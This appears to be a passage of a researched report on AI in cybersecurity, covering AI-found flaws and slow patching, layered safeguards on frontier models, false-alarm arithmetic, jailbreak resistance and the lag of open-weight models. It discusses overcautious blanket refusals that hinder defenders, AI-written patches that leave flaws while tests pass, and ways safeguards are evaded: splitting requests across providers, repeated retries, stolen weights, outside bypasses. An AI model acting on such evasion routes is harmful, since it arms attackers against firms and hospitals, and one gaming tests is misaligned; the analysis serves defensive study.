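Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders, is a much larger test on real software. Anthropic says about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May 2026. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

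Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and publishes running totals of the flaws it has reported and the patches it knows of. As of May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026). By November 2, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. It had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

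The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At the average pace of those five months, projects would need nearly four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. This estimate is probably too high because some reports are false alarms or describe flaws that aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

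In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low numbers suspicious, writing that there was "something fishy about the data", and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them while the flaws were unpatched, but outsiders later found errors in what it did release. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when its detailed list showed 202. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered several totals in November after learning that many reported findings were duplicates. The number of patches is the most useful figure, because a project's own maintainers have to agree that something needed fixing.

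Other defensive efforts have fixed a larger share of what they found.

| Effort | Found or reported | Patched | Who wrote the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 | 43 | The contest systems |
| Firefox, with Mythos Preview | 271 | 271 | The browser's own developers |
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 5,087 | 629 | Mostly the projects' maintainers |
| Trail of Bits' open-source project | 2,036 | 466 | Often supplied with the report |
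| British government trial | 407 | All the critical ones | The departments responsible |

The rows don't count the same things. The Firefox figure, for instance, includes only flaws that the developers fixed and excludes any they left unfixed. Still, organisations that control the code seem to fix much more of what they find. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers repairing their own programs. The security company Trail of Bits works on other people's code but usually proposes fixes with its bug reports. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 23 percent of its reports, nearly twice Anthropic's share.

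The British trial shows how cheap it has become to search for weaknesses. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used AI models to examine their public code. In a month they produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some of the weaknesses were already known and contained by other protections. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that any of the 407 had been exploited.

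AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller trial, in which the institute spent less than £1,000 on models to test a copy of its own research platform. One model, for under £150, found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. AISI's engineers fixed the flaw, which they doubted a routine review would have found. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity during the trial, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

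Google's Big Sleep agent looks for software flaws, and another Google system, CodeMender, writes the fixes. Murphy and Stone describe a case in which Google used AI to find a flaw in the widely used database SQLite that human reviewers had missed. The fix was ready before the flawed version came out, so no administrator had to install anything.

### Why fixes take so long

Somebody has to check each bug report before the bug can be fixed. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026 because so many were AI-written nonsense. These have since become rare, but the work has not shrunk. Stenberg says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each report now takes hours or days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Many describe a real bug that isn't a security problem, or repeat what somebody else found with the same tool. Reports rarely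 include a fix, although fixing a flaw is usually quick once he has confirmed it.

By November, the six outside firms that check findings for Anthropic had reviewed about one in six of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real. But fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had been sent to maintainers, partly because people are also needed to write the reports. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

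Deciding which reports are urgent is also difficult. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. In April, reviewers hired by Anthropic had nearly always agreed with the model. Maintainers may know that users rarely run the affected code or that another protection covers it, though they also have some reason to play down flaws in their own work. Overworked volunteers who can't trust the ratings have to read every report.

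A patch also has to remove the flaw without breaking the program. If the file server crashed on names longer than 200 characters, a patch that rejected every name over 20 would stop the crash but also block many of the staff's drawings. AI-written patches often fail this way. In *PatchBench* (2026), 83.1 percent of patches stopped the original crash, but agents solved only 45.3 percent of the tasks once the testers checked for other ways to trigger the flaw and for changes in the program's behavior. Larger budgets helped only a little. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026), Bressers interviews the co-author of another study with a similar result.

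*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that 10.3 percent of AI-written patches left the flaw in place while the program still worked. This mistake is more dangerous because ordinary tests would pass. The figure was 35 percent for flaws in permissions, which control what each user may do. These averages include models weaker than the best of late 2026, so they probably understate what a leading model can do. A maintainer who can't tell in advance which patches are bad still has to review them all.

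According to Anthropic, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. The projects the company has contacted have received seven or eight reports each. If one volunteer fixed these flaws one at a time at that pace, the last patch would be ready after about 15 weeks. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

A patch protects users only after they install it. Most programs contain open-source components, so a fix to a library may have to pass through the makers of several products before it reaches the engineering firm. Anthropic's count of patched flaws includes fixes that few users have installed yet. More discoveries also mean more patches to install, so an administrator who already takes two months to install a patch may take longer after a jump in published flaws like the one Epoch AI recorded in June.

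Some equipment is never patched. A hospital scanner may depend on an operating system that its maker no longer supports, and a factory may be unable to stop a machine to update it. Suppose that a tenth of the machines in the earlier calculation can never be patched. If an exploit appears after one day, the average exposure over the first year is about 62 days when administrators patch half of the remaining patchable machines every 20 days, and 42 days when they do so every five. Quadrupling the speed cuts exposure by only about a third, compared with more than three-quarters when every machine can be patched. Equipment that can't be patched needs other protection, such as being kept on a separate network.

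### Who gains now and who gains later

The SQLite case is a small example of the future that Anthropic hopes for, in which programmers catch most flaws before release. But better models alone won't end the dangerous period before then, because old software will stay in use for years on machines that nobody updates.

Murphy and Stone divide organisations into a "leading edge" and a "trailing edge". Google and Microsoft, on the leading edge, expect skilled attackers, employ large security teams and can change their systems quickly, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument applies to them. The trailing edge is much larger. In the survey of British businesses, only 40 percent used a second login check and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

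This neglect may have been a reasonable risk, because skilled attackers were scarce and a small firm was seldom worth their time. Murphy and Stone predicted in 2025 that AI would remove this protection by making each attack cheaper. The October 2026 campaign against more than 100 companies, at about $50 per break-in, supports their prediction. Patches from large suppliers don't fix a server that a small firm has set up badly. Moving its files to a well-run hosted service may therefore help the firm more than any AI tool it could buy, though it would then depend on the provider.

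Patching is harder and riskier for a hospital, which can't switch off a ward's equipment to test a patch and could harm patients if it makes a mistake. Separate networks and good backups could reduce the damage from a break-in even if a patch doesn't arrive in time. But Murphy and Stone note that organisations tend to raise their security spending sharply only after an attack, so many may start this work too late.

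AI increases volunteer maintainers' workload even when nobody attacks them. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says they have never been under more stress. After many websites went down in October 2026, Quintin (2026) pointed out in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70 percent of websites, depends on a small number of volunteers. Quintin, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants companies to contribute both money and staff. The staff may matter more at first, since a maintainer with 40 unread reports needs someone who can read them. But a company that supplies staff also protects competitors that use the same code for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to act.

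## Can limits on access hold?

AI companies can probably delay most attackers' access to new hacking abilities by several months, but they can't prevent it. Safeguards on a company's own models make misuse slower and riskier, though some people get past them. Open-weight models, which no company controls after release, have recently matched the hacking ability of the best closed models within four to seven months.

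### What each safeguard can catch

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can combine several safeguards, each of which relies on different information.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Harm that depends on facts outside the conversation |
| Automatic filters | Separate programs check requests and answers, and block some | Harmless-looking parts of a harmful project |
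| Account monitoring | The company looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations | Activity on other accounts or other companies' models |
| Identity checks | The company confirms who a customer is before giving more access | What the customer does later, or a thief using the customer's account |
| Bans | The company closes an abusive account | The same person under another name |

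OpenAI designed its safeguards for GPT-5.6 on the assumption that an attacker must complete several steps to do severe harm, so barriers at different steps give it several chances to intervene. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, a fast filter checks every conversation for content about hacking or biology. If it flags something, a slower model checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. Another filter monitors GPT-5.6's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer for a separate check.

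OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from those accounts, and the monitoring takes in more context. This doesn't help if a thief takes over a trusted customer's account, but the physical security key that OpenAI requires for Daybreak Blue makes such a takeover harder.

### Why intent is hard to judge

The filters on Claude Fable 5 are meant to block some requests from everyone, such as those for ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and ways to evade security software. Anthropic considers these much more useful to attackers than to defenders. Writing exploits, gaining privileges and moving between machines are harder to classify, because penetration testers do all three every day. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text of a request seldom makes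 that clear, so Fable 5 blocks this work too until Anthropic has better ways to limit it to people it trusts.

A harmful project can also consist of requests that no reasonable filter would block. Suppose a stranger wants to steal the engineering firm's drawings. Over two weeks, the stranger asks a model to explain a patch notice for the file server, write a program that uploads files, summarise a staff directory and convert drawings to another format. The firm's administrator might make the same four requests. The stranger's project is a crime because the firm never gave permission, but none of the requests shows this.

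Account monitoring can help, since the four requests together may look more suspicious than any one of them. But a contractor testing the firm's security could make the same requests. And if the stranger spreads the requests across models from several companies, no company has all four.

A company can avoid judging customers' intent by refusing a whole category of work. On December 8, 2026, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to break encryption (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos …*). A blanket ban is simple to apply, but it also stops researchers who look for weaknesses in order to fix them.

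Another way to limit access is to give customers a model's results but not let them use it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person must approve each fix, and the customer can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. This is one of the more promising safeguards because it gives a malicious customer much less help. Some risk remains, since a list of unpatched flaws in a widely used library would help an attacker as well as a maintainer.

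### The arithmetic of false alarms

If attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users is malicious, and a filter catches 95 percent of malicious users but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 95 of the 100 attackers and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users is malicious.

In general, if a share *r* of users is malicious, and the filter flags a share *d* of them and a share *f* of the rest, the malicious share of flagged users is

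rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Even a filter that caught all 100 attackers would still be wrong about 99 percent of the people it flagged. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the filter could flag at most about 1 in 10,500 innocent users, instead of 1 in 100.

A second, slower check can therefore help a great deal. If it cleared 99 percent of the innocent users and kept 95 percent of the attackers, about 90 attackers and 100 innocent people would remain. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but a slower model may well flag the same penetration testers that a fast filter mistook for attackers. Human reviewers could judge such cases better, but at ten minutes per account they would need about 1,680 hours to examine everyone the first filter flagged.

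A company can accept more false alarms when the consequences for the people it flags are mild. Fable 5 usually passes a flagged request to an older model, which is a fairly small inconvenience for an innocent user. Banning 9,999 innocent customers to remove 95 attackers would be much harder to justify. False alarms would also make up a smaller share of the filter's flags in a group with a higher proportion of attackers. If 1 in 100 of the people who ask for exploits is an attacker, about half of those the filter flags will be attackers.

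### How well safeguards resist attackers

The most recent detailed figures come from OpenAI, which tested its models in 2026 with techniques meant to get around their safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training methods for the model itself, so filters and monitoring may stop some of the requests it doesn't refuse. OpenAI also found that Astra resisted better than Sol over long sessions, which matters because an agent may work for hours.

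These are the company's own tests, and an attacker may find a technique that they don't include. Before it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for techniques that got past its safeguards on many kinds of request. A search that large makes it less likely that an easy technique remains, but can't rule one out. Outside testers have got past such safeguards. AISI got past those on GPT-5.5 with six hours of work, according to The Decoder.

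Newer models don't always resist this kind of misuse better than older ones. In November, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become easier to misuse in this way, and changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz says this only partly fixed the problem.

A persistent attacker can try more than once, so the refusal rate alone doesn't determine who succeeds. Suppose that each attempt gets a forbidden answer with probability *a*, and that after each refusal the company closes the account with probability *b*. The attacker's chance of getting an answer before losing the account is

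a / (a + (1 − a)b)

If the model answers 8.5 percent of harmful requests and the company never closes accounts, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. If one refusal in ten leads to a ban, the attacker's chance of getting an answer before being banned is about 48 percent, and if half do, it is about 16 percent. The calculation treats attempts as independent, and a real attacker usually needs more than one answer. Still, refusals protect much better when the company also monitors accounts, and bans work better with identity checks, because otherwise the attacker can open another account.

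The complaints Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums are some evidence that safeguards also work outside tests. The absence of Fable and Mythos models from the attacks Anthropic reported in September is further evidence. But an attacker who finds safeguards too much trouble can switch to an open-weight model.

### How far open-weight models trail

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, AISI tests an open-weight model, finds closed models that did about as well on the same tasks, and counts the months between their release dates. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. In July 2026, AISI put it at 4 to 7 months.

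The July estimate is based mainly on 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suit someone with technical training but little hacking experience, and the eight hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

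The upper end of the estimate comes from longer attacks, which AISI tests on cyber ranges. On one range, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. The estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind. AISI gives the cyber ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

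If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model that is four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This assumes steady progress, and AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

An early test came that month, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. AISI examined the model with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 steps of The Last Ones and finished the range once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16, so Kimi K3's result fitted the estimated lag.

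Kimi K3 was also well behind at writing exploits. It didn't fully exploit any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models exploited about 20. But this is weak evidence of a longer lag in exploit writing, because the only model to fully exploit any of the flaws in Lee and Brumley's main test, Mythos Preview, was just three months older than Kimi K3.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that an open-weight model had caught up with one of the closed models that Anthropic restricts most tightly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI compared it with Mythos 5, from June, on three new cyber ranges. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but did not modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks.

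Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives these results.

| Range | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small network with antivirus software, stricter login rules and signed traffic | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, reached step 20 of 23 on average | Finished 2 of 10 attempts, reached step 19 on average |
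| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, with one vulnerable website exposed; patched machines and accounts with fewer privileges | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | Finished none of 10, reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted route | Finished none of 12 attempts | Finished none of 12 attempts |

The results don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. With three successes in ten attempts, its true success rate on Doing Life could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent. The average step counts are more informative, and they are nearly equal. AISI didn't test exploit writing this time, so the two models may still differ at that. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks, and both Doing Life ranges had a planted route.

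A successful attack cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failed attempts may cost more, since an agent that never finishes can use its whole budget of 200 million tokens. Even so, these sums are small compared with what a criminal could demand from a firm.

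Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. Its weights, which are needed to run it privately, came five to six months after Mythos 5. The lag has held, but the models now arriving are far more capable than those of a year ago. If the lag continues, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin.

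Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to limit the risk by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. The model might have scored even higher otherwise, but it clearly could still hack. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general skill in programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at the work most customers want.

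The result also weakens the case for some restrictions on closed models. Fable 5's filters are supposed to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. As open-weight models improve, they can find more of these flaws themselves, and blocking Fable 5 from finding the same ones mainly hinders defenders.

### Theft, imitation and computing power

A thief who copied a closed model's weights could end the delay at once, and would get the model without filters or monitoring. The files are large but not too large to steal. Kimi K3's weights are 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, and Anthropic's September report describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from a single company. Copying 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours over a connection of one billion bits per second. If a developer limited outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, copying would take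 about 130 days, giving the developer much longer to notice.

OpenAI says it encrypts saved copies of Astra and similar models and has isolated its systems more strictly. Encryption makes a stolen copy useless unless the thief also gets the key. The most likely thief is probably a government, which would have good reason to keep the stolen copy secret. A few skilled attackers would then get the model early, while most criminals would still have to wait.

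Competitors can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called *distillation*. Safeguards on the stronger model may limit what they gain. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did well on ordinary tests but poorly at exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, which would leave few good examples among Claude's answers. This is plausible, but it assumes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on those answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results don't confirm or rule it out, because AISI tested that model on networks, not on exploit writing.

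In November, OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. This could slow competitors down, but they can also use reinforcement learning to teach a model to hack without those answers.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle to training a leading model than to using one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so it won't run on an ordinary laptop. Holding its weights would take at least ten chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. But an attacker can rent the chips, or pay a company that already runs the model, as the $42 attacks show. Some criminals also run models on stolen cloud accounts. Hosting companies could monitor their customers, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. The cost of computing therefore limits the number of attacks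 a gang can carry out more than its ability to attack at all. Moonshot also attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, which may matter to businesses but is unlikely to deter criminals.

### What a few months can buy

A delay of four to seven months gives a software maker time to fix many flaws, but the share of machines that get the fixes in time depends heavily on the exact length. Suppose a lone volunteer starts fixing a project's flaws as soon as vetted defenders get a new model and, at the average pace Anthropic reports, finishes in about 15 weeks. Suppose also that administrators then patch half of the remaining machines every 20 days. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared after four months, about 59 percent of machines would still lack the last patch, compared with about 3 percent if it appeared after seven months.

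This assumes that defenders find all the flaws on the first day, which they won't, and that attackers can't get past the closed model's safeguards in the meantime. A skilled attacker who gets past them faces no delay, and a government with its own advanced models may not have to wait either.

The head start can also repeat. By the time an open-weight model matches Mythos 5, vetted defenders may be using something better, and they will have had months to look for the flaws the open-weight model can find. A browser maker that searches its code with each new model can stay ahead for as long as open-weight models lag behind.

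A few months is too short for work that takes years, such as replacing hospital equipment that no longer receives updates, and may be too short to secure a whole network. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed against Zero Energy, but few small firms could afford the months of specialist work that went into that network. Most firms would do better to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice and put basic protections in place first. Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes got past such protections on Doing Life, but most of its attempts failed, even with nobody watching.
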